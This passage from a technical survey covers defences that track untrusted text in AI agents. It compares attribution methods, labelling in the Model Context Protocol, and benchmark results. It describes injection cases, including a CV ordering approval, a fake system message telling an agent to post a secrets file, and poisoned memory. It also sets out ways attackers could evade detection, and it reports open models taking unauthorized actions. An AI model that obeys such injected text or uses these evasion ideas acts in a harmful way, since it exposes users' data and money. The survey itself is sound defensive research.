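No security decision in RTBAS depends on the 81% accuracy, which would be alarming if one did. The system joins the labels of the regions that seem relevant, hides every region with a more restrictive label, and only then has the agent write its tool call. RTBAS is therefore one of the methods that answer again, where a wrong estimate mostly lowers the quality of the answer. If text in the stranger's email leads the judge to mark the email irrelevant, the agent never reads it.

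On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy, with either method. One injection succeeded because it was in text labeled as trusted. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention scores. Completion was lowest on the Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on content from an untrusted website. On the banking tasks, both methods roughly doubled the running time and the price.

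Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. The system was supposed to ask the user before a tool call disclosed private data. With the judge, the system asked needlessly in three tasks and failed to ask in four, while attention scores led to six needless questions and four failures to ask. When the system fails to ask, it has usually hidden data that the task needed.

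A stricter test compared the estimated label with the exact categories of private data in each tool call. The judge's labels were correct for 70% of calls, and labels based on attention scores were correct for 57.3%. Labeling every call as containing every category was correct for 56.7%, so attention scores were hardly better than no attribution on this test.

### Measuring how far the output moves

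*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) defines influence precisely. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A span of text, such as the stranger's email, has a lot of influence if adding a little random noise to its embeddings, while leaving the rest of the prompt alone, would change the probabilities of the next token a lot.

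Let U be the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction, and let Y be the token the model writes. The flow from the span to the output is the *mutual information* I(U; Y), which measures how much someone learns about U by seeing Y. It is zero if the noise never affects the output.

Computing I(U; Y) exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the model near the actual prompt:

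1. The *Jacobian* J is a table of derivatives. It gives the change in the model's final hidden state for a small change in the span's embeddings.
2. The matrix W converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.
3. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ measures how much a change in those scores changes the probabilities p.

Together these give

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

For a small nudge u to the embeddings, the new next-token distribution differs from the old one by about ½uᵀMu, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. The GIF score is

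GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

where I on the right is the identity matrix. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of M, this equals

½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

Each eigenvalue measures how detectable a small change in one direction is in the output, and directions with no effect add nothing. Using base-2 logarithms gives the result in bits.

In the main example, an agent screens job applicants. Its trusted instructions are to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the candidate regardless and assign a salary of $200,000. The agent follows this instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the rest of the context.

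The ranking is right, but someone still has to choose a cutoff for assigning labels, because even the harmless context has a score of 16 bits. The size of the score also depends on the chosen value of τ.

Computing M directly would take thousands of passes through a large model, so Štorek and colleagues estimate its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, by sending random vectors through the network and back. GIF is at most ½τ × trace(M) when both sides use natural logarithms. A few vectors are enough to rank the input tokens well. In a test on 150 output tokens, a single-rank estimate had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the exact scores. Estimating magnitudes accurately takes more vectors, and their formula gives 402 for 99% confidence that an estimate is within 10% of the true value.

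### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is *locally sound*, which means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof first compares the noisy output with the model's original output instead of with the average noisy output, which can only increase the measured flow. It then shows that this larger quantity equals ½τ × trace(M), up to o(τ), and that GIF differs from that by even less. Štorek and colleagues checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean.

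So for tiny changes around the prompt the model actually read, GIF doesn't understate the flow. The theorem doesn't specify how tiny the changes must be. It also concerns changes to embeddings, and real text can't change by tiny amounts, because replacing a word gives a quite different embedding. The theorem gives no bound on what would happen if the stranger had written a different email, or none.

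That gap matters most when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Xu and colleagues proved that, if the Jacobian stays bounded, scores of this kind approach zero as that probability approaches 1, even if the span determines which token it is. In their example, a model chooses between two tokens. Suppose these are "approve" and "reject", and a number u in an email sets the log-odds of "approve" to βu. The table applies the formula for M to several values of β, with u = 1.

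| β | Chance of "approve" with u = 1 | Chance of "approve" with u = −1 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0045 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.0000008 |

In the last row, the email completely controls the decision, but its score is almost zero. The model already gives its answer a probability close to 1, so a tiny change in u has almost no effect. The theorem still holds, but the taint label is supposed to record whether the email could have determined the answer.

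Confident outputs are common. In Xu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens for one in five outputs. GIF can still work on a tool call with many tokens if the model is less sure of some of them, but it has little to measure in a confident one-word decision.

Štorek and colleagues also describe an agent that turns private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment mentions a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, while an attention method gives it 9%. The zero is probably right here because the address isn't in the comment. But a zero shouldn't be taken as proof that an input had no influence, since a secret can affect a decision without appearing in the text.

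### How well GIF finds the injected text

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open models on AgentDojo and MSB, which both contain prompt injections, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether browser agents leak private data. For each tool call, they took the highest-scoring input tokens and counted how many belonged to the known injection or private data. A good method should find more such tokens in runs where the attack or leak succeeded.

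The table shows results for the top ten tokens, averaged over the six models. Each number is the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Benchmark | GIF | Simple gradient | RTBAS attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| MSB | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| AgentDAM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The simple gradient measures only how the inputs affect the score of the token the model wrote. It did nearly as well as GIF, so most of GIF's advantage over attention comes from using gradients, and its more elaborate theory adds little to the ranking. Attention did better than GIF for one model, Gemma 4 31B, on AgentDojo.

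Štorek and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, to identify the influential text. GIF's average score was 11% higher, and its analysis cost about $16 per model, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5.

In one AgentDojo run, an injection told the agent to send the body of a particular email to an attacker's address. The agent sent something else to that address, and the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injection, which is useful to know even though the attacker didn't get the requested email.

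In the test, the malicious tokens are already known, but a real system can track only which tokens are untrusted. Harmless untrusted text often has a large and proper influence, as the colleagues' emails do under AgentDojo's strict labels. Štorek and colleagues therefore also tried showing the one to three most influential passages to a language model, which then allowed or denied the tool call. With three passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B could match GPT-5.5 reading the whole transcript on AgentDojo and MSB, at less than 1/81 of the cost.

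This method detects attacks efficiently, but it is no longer a labelling rule, because a model makes the final decision after reading the passages most likely to contain an injection. An attacker can tailor those passages to that model.

### Setting the cutoff from labelled examples

None of these scores has a natural cutoff. Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, sets one so that the method misses only a chosen share of real flows.

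Sightline records how much each attention head attends to each input while the model writes its output, and a simple classifier learns which patterns indicate that the model used an input. This works much better than the attention method in Štorek and colleagues' comparison, probably because Sightline keeps the heads separate. A model often attends to text it doesn't use, and averaging over heads hides the difference.

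To set the cutoff, Xu and colleagues take one real flow from each of n other software projects and sort the flows by score. The cutoff is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 999 projects and α = 1%, it is the tenth-lowest score. A real flow from a new project then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the cutoff.

In tests on ordinary programs that call language models, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary taints, depending on the model. It removed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best older method did under the same limit on missed flows, and it took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. When Xu and colleagues used it for an agent's labels, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack call through the policy.

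The 1% limit assumes *exchangeability*, which roughly means that a new project could just as well have been one of the projects used to set the cutoff. This is plausible for another company's email summariser but not for an email whose author wants a low score, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for that email.

### Checking the logs afterwards

NeuroTaint, the detector from *Ghost in the Agent*, reads an agent's logs after a run and looks for flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tools. It can help someone find out which email caused a payment, but it runs too late to prevent the payment.

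NeuroTaint first looks for content that moved from the source to the tool call:

1. It inserts a unique code into each untrusted text and checks whether the code turns up in the call.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the call share.
3. It compares their meanings using sentence embeddings, which should catch paraphrases.
4. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the source, in case the relevant sentence is buried in a long page.

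If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a *counterfactual* test. It replaces the untrusted text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. The test is meant to catch text that changes the agent's choice of tool without appearing in the call. This prediction is weaker evidence than running the agent again.

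TaintBench, NeuroTaint's set of 400 test scenarios, covers 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow. The table breaks down NeuroTaint's errors, and those attributed to FIDES, by type.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real flow (errors are misses)** | **200** | **13** | **92** |
| Text copied exactly or nearly so | 60 | 0 | 15 |
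| Text paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Text carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Untrusted text affects which tool is called | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Source marked as trusted or not labelled | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Other | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| **No real flow (errors are false alarms)** | **200** | **16** | **106** |
| Output merely on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write from its own knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
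| Source and tool both used, but nothing flows | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, ordinary run | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint gave a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output was on the same topic as an untrusted source. These scenarios are a small part of the benchmark, but an assistant that summarises email routinely produces such output. In the running example, NeuroTaint might well flag the stranger's email if it happened to mention the project.

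Some details of the setup also favour NeuroTaint. The comparison of meanings used a cutoff of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If that term refers to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the higher cutoff would have suppressed false alarms in a way nobody could reproduce without knowing in advance which runs were harmless.

The labels are also approximate, because a scenario counts as having a real flow if its design calls for one, even if the flow doesn't occur in a particular run. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the intended flows when GPT-4.1 mini ran the agent, but only 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 did. The paper attributes the drop to stronger models refusing some of the suspicious calls, which leaves fewer flows to find.

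### Why FIDES missed 92 flows

A conservative tracker should catch all 15 cases of nearly exact copying. In Costa and colleagues' design, the call or its argument would carry the label U whether the planner had read the untrusted text or only passed it along by name.

The baseline in *Ghost in the Agent* instead looked for known paths between sources and sensitive tools, using the same lists as NeuroTaint. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses. The paper doesn't explain why, but the path rule may not have covered the way those frameworks connect their tools.

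Other misses have clearer causes. The baseline missed nine of the ten scenarios in which a source was marked as trusted or had no label, and a tracker can't correct a label that was wrong from the start. It also missed 25 of the 30 flows across sessions or agents, because it had no record of the original source when a later session used the stored text. Costa and colleagues' planning loop would label the text untrusted when the agent stored it, if the storage kept the label.

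The comparison is therefore better evidence about a simple path rule than about FIDES. The rule was right in 202 of 400 scenarios, about what chance would give. A conservative tracker with correct and lasting labels would have missed none of the flows but raised at least 140 false alarms, one for each harmless scenario in which the agent used both an untrusted source and a sensitive tool.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

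If each step has the same independent chance m of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in n steps is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss rate per step | At least one miss in 10 steps | At least one miss in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 6.5% (NeuroTaint on TaintBench) | 49% | 97% |

A method that detects 98% of real flows will probably miss at least one in a 50-step run, if every step has a flow to detect and misses are independent. Most runs have fewer flows, and most flows come from harmless text, so most misses do no damage. Misses also aren't independent, because a method that misses an email's influence at one step will probably miss it at the next. Fewer runs therefore contain a miss, but those that do contain more of them. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse it.

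Missing an input's influence at one step can make later labels wrong too. Suppose the system overlooks an untrusted source's influence on a summary at step 3 and wrongly labels the summary T. If the planner uses that summary at step 20, even a perfect attribution method would trace the decision to a trusted source, because the labels no longer record the untrusted source's influence and no later step will restore it.

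False alarms also persist, but they only add restrictions. They block tasks or lead to unnecessary questions, which adds to approval fatigue. They can also outnumber the real alarms. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in 8% of TaintBench's harmless scenarios. If 1 in 100 of an agent's sensitive calls had a real flow, 10,000 calls would produce about 94 correct alarms and 792 false ones at the same error rates. The actual false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher, because it depends mostly on how often the agent writes about the same topics as its untrusted sources.

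For an agent that can move money, a missed attack is usually worse than a blocked task. The user notices a blocked task and can finish it by hand, but may not notice a payment to the wrong account until the money is gone. This favours conservative labels for such actions and estimated labels where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Attackers who write to avoid attribution

*AttriGuard* criticises defences that look for suspicious content, because attackers can rephrase their instructions or disguise them as part of a normal workflow. One of its examples contained no obvious injection and got past a detector. *AttriGuard* instead tests what caused the tool call. This is a better test because an injection must affect the agent's actions to succeed, whatever its wording, although an attacker may be able to hide that influence too.

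The experiments on RTBAS, GIF and NeuroTaint use attacks designed to hijack the agent, and none reports a test with text optimised to fool the attribution method. Their error rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the method or don't try to avoid it.

Attackers could exploit how these methods work to avoid detection. GIF's score falls when the model is very confident, and attackers already want the model to be confident about obeying, so a more reliable attack could also be harder to detect. NeuroTaint did worst on text that the agent had paraphrased several times, so an attacker could inject instructions that tell the agent to summarise them, save the summary and work from that.

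Methods that remove one input at a time can give misleading results when text is repeated, as Xu and colleagues' test with copied passages showed. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a removal test of this kind before an agent takes a privileged action. If an untrusted passage influences the action more than the user's request does, the system cleans the passage and hides the agent's earlier reasoning, which the passage may have affected. Testing only before privileged actions reduces the computation needed.

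Now suppose the stranger sends the same instruction in two emails. With both in the context, the model has a 90% chance of making the payment. If either email is enough, removing one leaves the chance at 90%, so each seems to have no influence, even though removing both would reduce the chance to almost zero. Xu and colleagues prove the general result for any number of interchangeable copies. A defender can avoid the problem by removing all the untrusted text together, but then can't tell which email was responsible.

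Public models may also help the attacker test an email before sending it. Štorek and colleagues found that Qwen 3 0.6B could compute GIF scores for a model 200 times its size, with almost no loss in detection. This lets companies use GIF with closed models, whose internal values they can't see. But anyone can download the same small model, score several versions of an email and send the one with the lowest score.

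RTBAS is less exposed because it hides the email when the score is low. The attacker can still influence which regions it hides and could spoil the task that way, but fooling the screener doesn't let the agent act on text that the label leaves out.

### Graded labels

All of these methods produce a score and then reduce it to a yes or no. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests keeping the score. A *graded label* would record how much information an output carries about each labelled input, as in quantitative information flow, a field that measures leaks in bits. The summary's label might show that it carries a lot of information about the manager's email and very little about the stranger's. The paper also suggests measuring the effect of removing or changing inputs, and tracing the model's internal mechanisms well enough to apply ordinary information-flow control to them. It presents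 all three as research directions.

The argument for graded labels is that they could stay informative in long runs, for example by distinguishing the email that dictated a payment from one that merely happened to be in the mailbox. They would also let each tool have its own cutoff. If p is the probability that an attacker influenced a call, C the cost of blocking a legitimate call and L the loss from allowing a malicious one, blocking is worthwhile when

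p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a blocked task costs the user $10. If a bad calendar event also costs $10 to sort out, the cutoff for blocking is 50%. For a $50,000 payment, the cutoff is about 0.02%.

The formula takes a probability, but none of the scores in this section is a probability. GIF measures sensitivity in bits, and one bit was enough to release the payment to the dishonest supplier.

Graded labels are also difficult to combine over many steps. Suppose a system estimates that the stranger's email contributed 10% of a summary, and that the summary contributed 10% of a later message. Multiplying the two gives 1%, which may be below the cutoff even if that 1% is the attacker's full account number. Adding up upper limits on the information flow would be safer, but over a long run the totals would grow until every label was high again.

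The proposal also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which counts labels among the parts of a system that have to work correctly. A graded label computed from a model's internals would make one of those parts an estimate, which an attacker can try to manipulate.

For a calendar event, that may be acceptable. For the $50,000 payment, the policy could allow the call only if a method showed that the chance of an attacker's influence was below 1 in 5,000. None of the methods here comes close to that error rate, even on texts whose authors weren't trying to fool it, so the policy would block the payment under a graded label just as it does under U.

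## Carrying labels between tools, sessions and agents

Girrens and Wang use an example to show how an attack can remain in storage until a later task. On Monday, a user asks an agent to find an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember its details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. An attacker controls the account number on the invoice, which the agent saved in Monday's note. If the note is plain text, nothing marks it as untrusted on Tuesday, and a system that treats its own memory as trusted will label it T.

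A label can be lost when an agent sends a summary to another agent or receives a result from a tool. The label is separate from the text, so some program has to store it and send it along with the text. If any program drops it, the next one has no record of how far the text can be trusted. In *Ghost in the Agent*, a simple tracker without such a record missed most flows across sessions or agents.

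### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A *server* offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox, and a *client* inside the agent's program calls them. Calls and results are structured messages with a `_meta` field for extra information, where Microsoft puts the labels. Programs that don't support labels can ignore the field and work as before, but then they don't pass the labels on.

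Each message is a tree whose parts are called *nodes*. For example, a call contains arguments, and an argument may contain a list. Microsoft's design attaches labels to chosen nodes and identifies them in JSONPath notation, where `$` is the whole message and `$.arguments.content` is the argument named `content`. A label spreads down to the nodes inside its own node and up to the nodes that contain it, if those have no label of their own. So if a mail server puts the label U on only the body of one email, the unlabelled list containing that email becomes untrusted too.

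In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to post a message to a channel in Teams, the company's chat program. The call carries two labels:

| Node | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `$` (the whole call) | U | Everyone |
| `$.arguments.content` (the message text) | T | Two named users |

The agent has read something untrusted, so the call is labelled U. The message text comes from a trusted source that only two people may read. Since the context is still public, the planner probably passed the text by name without reading it.

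A server can also send a policy for each tool, in the `_meta` field of its tool list. Microsoft writes these policies in Rego, a language for access rules. The policy for posting to a channel works like this:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, get the list of channel members from the Teams server. If all of them may read the text, allow the call.
3. If some of them may not, ask the user, and name the people who would gain access.

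Step 1 is robust declassification, the rule that FIDES uses for sending mail. It is too lenient for Alex's unanswered mail, where the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. If mail from colleagues counts as trusted, step 1 lets the agent send Priya's sales figures to Marco without checking whether he is a permitted reader. To protect the figures, the mail tool needs a policy that starts at step 2.

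### Which servers to believe

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that an untrusted server can lie in its tool annotations, which are hints about its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. Labels have the same weakness, because a server can return a malicious web page and label it T.

A client could guard against this by assigning its own label to the server and joining it with the label the server supplies. If the client considers the server untrusted, the result is U ⊔ T = U, so the server can add restrictions but never remove them. Someone still has to decide which servers to label T, and the maintainers report that most clients currently treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it.

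Most servers don't send labels. For these, Microsoft has released a *gateway*, a program that sits between the client and the server and adds labels. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy.

A quicker option is to infer labels from the existing hints. Microsoft suggests assuming that every argument flows into the result, and labelling the result untrusted if the tool interacts with the outside world and private if it requires a login. Under this scheme, a destructive tool might always need the user's approval.

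The Model Context Protocol's hint about whether a tool interacts with the outside world is an unreliable basis for an integrity label. The protocol's maintainers note that "external" may mean outside the company's network or just outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A company might reasonably describe its customer database as internal even though customers typed much of the text in it.

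### How GitHub labels a repository

GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, can now attach a label to each result. It labels files and issues from a public repository as untrusted and public, and those from a private repository as trusted and private, according to Microsoft, which worked on the feature with GitHub. (An issue is a bug report or request that people discuss on the repository's page.)

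The rule is convenient because an agent that works only in private repositories keeps a trusted context, but those repositories contain plenty of text from outsiders. Engineers paste in customers' bug reports, copy code from other projects and store logs that contain whatever users typed.

Suppose an engineer pastes a customer's report into a private issue, and the report contains a hidden instruction to post a confidential file in a public repository. The server labels the issue (T, private). The policy in Microsoft's account of the GitHub attack blocks public posts from a context labelled (U, private), but this context is labelled (T, private), so the policy would let the agent publish the file.

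An earlier, more cautious pull request by GitHub's gokhanarkan labelled all issue search results untrusted, because users write issues. It gave a search across several repositories the join of their labels. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, includes a sample tool that also labels every issue untrusted. GitHub's server therefore labels an issue in a private repository T, while Microsoft's sample code labels it U. Agents that pass labels to each other need the same definition of "trusted", which they may not currently have.

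The stricter rule would prevent the attack through the pasted report, but reading one private issue would then taint the whole run. A compromise might be to trust files that have passed code review and distrust issues and comments. Labelling each comment by its author wouldn't be enough, because the engineer who pasted the report is a trusted author.

### The attack on a triage agent

Agent Framework's security module is based on FIDES. One part labels each tool result and can hide untrusted text from the planner. Another part checks the context label before each call. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates the module with an agent that sorts issues in a public repository. The agent can read issues and files, post comments, and write files to correct typos.

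An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but ends with a fake system message. In it, the attacker tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and post its contents as a comment. Hiding is switched off in the demonstration, so the planner reads the whole issue and may obey the fake message. The context starts as (T, public).

| Step | What the agent does | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
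|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue | (U, public) | (U, public) |
| 2 | Reads `.env` | (T, private) | (U, private) |
| 3 | Tries to post the contents | The check blocks the call | (U, private) |

The developer has limited the comment tool to public data, so step 3 fails. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the attack would have failed under a different rule, which is that the file-writing tool cannot run in an untrusted context.

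The limit on comments doesn't depend on integrity, so it would also stop the attack through the pasted report, even with the wrong integrity label. But it also blocks useful work. The agent reads files so that it can quote relevant code, and the demonstration labels every file private. Once the agent has read the code, it can't post a comment without the user's approval. Labelling files from a public repository as public would solve this, provided that something else identified the secret ones.

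The module can't represent the email case, because its confidentiality labels form a scale of three levels (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. Priya's and Marco's emails would both be private. A mail tool that accepts private data would send Marco the figures, and one that accepts only public data would block nearly every reply.

### What to assume about a tool without labels

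Developers will forget to label some tools. In May 2026, Microsoft wrote that Agent Framework treated output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and asked users whether the default should be stricter. Its documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public, and says that an unlabeled tool therefore "fails closed rather than open".

That is true only for integrity. "Public" is the most permissive confidentiality label, so a secret can still leak if someone forgets a label. If nobody has labelled the mail tool, Priya's sales figures arrive as (U, public), and a tool limited to public data will accept them.

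| Default label | If the output contains an attack | If the output contains a secret | If the output is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, public) | The attack can trigger any action | The secret can leak | No cost |
| (U, public) | Checks on integrity still work | The secret can leak | The output taints the context |
| (U, private) | Checks on integrity still work | Checks on confidentiality still work | The output taints the context and blocks public posts |

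The drawback in the last column can be absurd for a simple tool, such as an unlabelled one that returns the current time. With hiding on, the module's default, the planner gets a variable name instead of the time. If it queries the quarantined model for the time, the answer is also untrusted. With hiding off, calling the tool taints the rest of the run.

A sensible default would mark every unlabeled result untrusted, and also private if the tool used the user's login. A public web search would come back as (U, public) and a mailbox as (U, private). This default would also give developers a reason to label harmless tools. Microsoft's scheme for inferring labels from hints is more lenient because it marks a result untrusted only if the tool interacts with the outside world. APPA, the permission system from Kravchenko and colleagues, avoids choosing a default by leaving the label unknown until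 a check needs it.

The documentation also describes a fallback that seems to conflict with the default. If a tool has no labels of its own, its output gets the combined label of its inputs. That suits a tool that shortens text, but the output of a tool that fetches web pages would be labelled trusted whenever the address was trusted. Girrens and Wang avoid this problem in SPA by joining the input labels with a fixed label for each tool's output, so the fetching tool's output is labelled U even if the address is trusted.

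Developers can find needless restrictions by switching off blocking and reading a log of what the policies would have blocked. The log won't show secrets mislabelled as public, because that mistake never triggers a check.

### What has shipped and what the protocol has adopted

None of Microsoft's work is a finished, general product yet.

| Component | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from GitHub's MCP server | Optional, switched on by a setting | One label for each whole result |
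| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Experimental, behind a flag called `FIDES_IFC` | Policies for selected GitHub tools, and no other servers |
| Agent Framework's security module | Experimental, from version 1.3.0 | Python only |
| Labelling gateway | Open-source prototype | Selected tools in Microsoft's mail and Teams servers |

Copilot CLI keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to the next call. This is a version of the basic planner and likewise tends to taint everything. If a call breaks a policy, the user sees a dialog.

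The GitHub labels are very new. The 11 May 2026 version of *ifc* (2026), the code package that defines them, had a labelling function for only one tool, which returns the user's own profile.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted labels. The closest proposal, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* from April 2026 lists it as a draft, and the group the charter set up can make recommendations but not decisions. MCP's *Key Changes* for the 28 July revision contains nothing on trust or information flow, and neither does MCP's list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry is from October.

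The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't seem close to adopting labels. Its roadmap, updated on 16 November, names five priority areas that get faster review, and labels aren't among them. According to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the next release is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final two and a half months earlier. A draft outside the priority areas will probably miss that deadline, so the earliest likely date for adoption is September 2027.

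Microsoft intends to develop a proposal with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) community, and in the meantime its labels can be sent in `_meta`. But the MCP maintainers point out that off-the-shelf clients won't read a field they don't recognize. Even a standard might not be enough to get the labels adopted. Most developers haven't adopted the protocol's existing annotations for a text's intended audience and priority, and the roadmap mentions deprecating them for that reason.

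The July revision simplified one design question by removing sessions from the protocol. A server can no longer store a context label in a shared session, so the client has to keep the label and send it with each call, as Copilot CLI already does.

### Labels on stored results

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results from one request to the next. SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The planner sees only the description, which contains the format of the data and a note on what the result represents. The planner writes that note itself before the tool runs, so an attacker can't put instructions in it.

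This is how SPA would handle the Acme invoice:

1. On Monday, SPA stores the invoice with the label U and a description such as "details of the Acme invoice".
2. On Tuesday, the planner reads the description and writes a complete plan to retrieve the invoice, extract the account number and pay it.
3. Before anything runs, the checker goes through the plan. The retrieved invoice gets its stored label back, joined with the program-counter label, so the account number is U.
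4. The payment tool requires T, and the checker rejects the whole plan.

The attacker doesn't get paid, but an honest supplier wouldn't either, because its account number would have the same label. The user can get around this by typing the account number into the request, since SPA gives the request's label to any value taken from it.

If the checker rejects a plan, the request ends and the planner can't revise it. Girrens and Wang chose this so that neither tool results nor the checker's objections could influence a revised plan. Checking the plan before running it also prevents a forbidden payment at the end from leaving the work half done, though a tool may still fail while the plan is running.

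To test storage, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. They planted the injections at the start. The table shows SPA's results with GPT-5.4 nano on the original and split tasks.

| Version of SPA | Original: tasks completed | Original: attacks successful | Divided: tasks completed | Divided: attacks successful |
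|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Labels on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Labels off, planner reads stored values | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Labels nearly halved the number of completed tasks and prevented very few attacks. On the original tasks, they stopped four of 949 attacks, all against the same banking task. On the divided tasks with labels on, AgentDojo wrongly counted two attacks as successful even though the checker had rejected the plan.

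This is weak evidence against the labels, because the attacks hardly tested them. The attacks consist of injected instructions, which SPA's planner never reads, whether or not the labels are on. The labels are meant to stop a bad value, such as the attacker's account number, from passing through a good plan. Even showing the planner the stored text raised the attacks' success rate only to 0.6%, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark is a poor test of attacks that wait in memory.

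The findings are more informative about whether an agent can use stored results without reading them. When an earlier request stored something relevant, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time with labels off and 89.9% with labels on. The rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4% if cases where the earlier request stored nothing count as failures.

SPA also has a mode that hides tool descriptions from the planner, in case an attacker wrote one of them. A separate model call uses only the user's request to work out what tools the task would need. The planner writes its plan with these imagined tools, and SPA then looks for real ones that match. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and with labels on, SPA completed 6.7% of the original tasks.

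### Checking provenance at the tool call

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* presents CXI, a system that rejects a read from an agent's memory if the label is missing or out of date. Text that an agent copies into a comment or ticket becomes untrusted again when another agent reads it. Safety therefore doesn't depend on passing the label between agents, as long as the second agent also uses CXI or a similar system.

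CXI makes its main check immediately before a tool acts. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The log can reasonably determine which file the agent opens, but it shouldn't determine whether a change has been approved or how often the agent retries a command. CXI requires three kinds of permission:

- *Field authority* covers each protected argument, such as a recipient or a file path. The value has to come from trusted data or from trusted code that checked it for that particular field.
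- *Effect authority* covers content that the tool will act on, such as a code patch. Trusted code has to approve the exact change, including the version of the files it applies to.
- *Invocation authority* covers the call itself, including its timing and any repetition.

All three must refer to the same *action manifest*, a record of the exact call. If anything changes after the checks, the manifest no longer matches and the call fails. Permission to make the call can be used only once.

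Invocation authority covers whether anyone authorised a tool call, which labels on the call's arguments don't show. For example, an email could lead an agent to pay a genuine invoice twice. The amount and account number are correct and may both be labelled T, but nobody authorised the second payment.

CXI tracks influence instead of wording. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but the choice of that tool counts as untrusted if an email prompted it. CXI again withholds text from the model, this time for one argument at a time, rather than estimating influence from the model's output. With open models, its reference design generates each protected argument from a separate prompt containing only trusted text and approved values. With commercial models, whose inner workings aren't visible, one step reads the untrusted text and another writes the argument without seeing it. The faster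 versions tested on open models exclude fewer kinds of influence than the reference design.

When open models had to choose between an authorised and an unauthorised action, they chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. Describing the policy in the prompt reduced that to 67. CXI's checks prevented all of the unauthorised actions from running.

In 400 runs with a coding agent, CXI recorded no unauthorised arguments, effects or calls, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 runs failed for various reasons:

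| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| CXI couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| No approval for the proposed change | 61 |
| Change approved and made, but the task failed | 35 |

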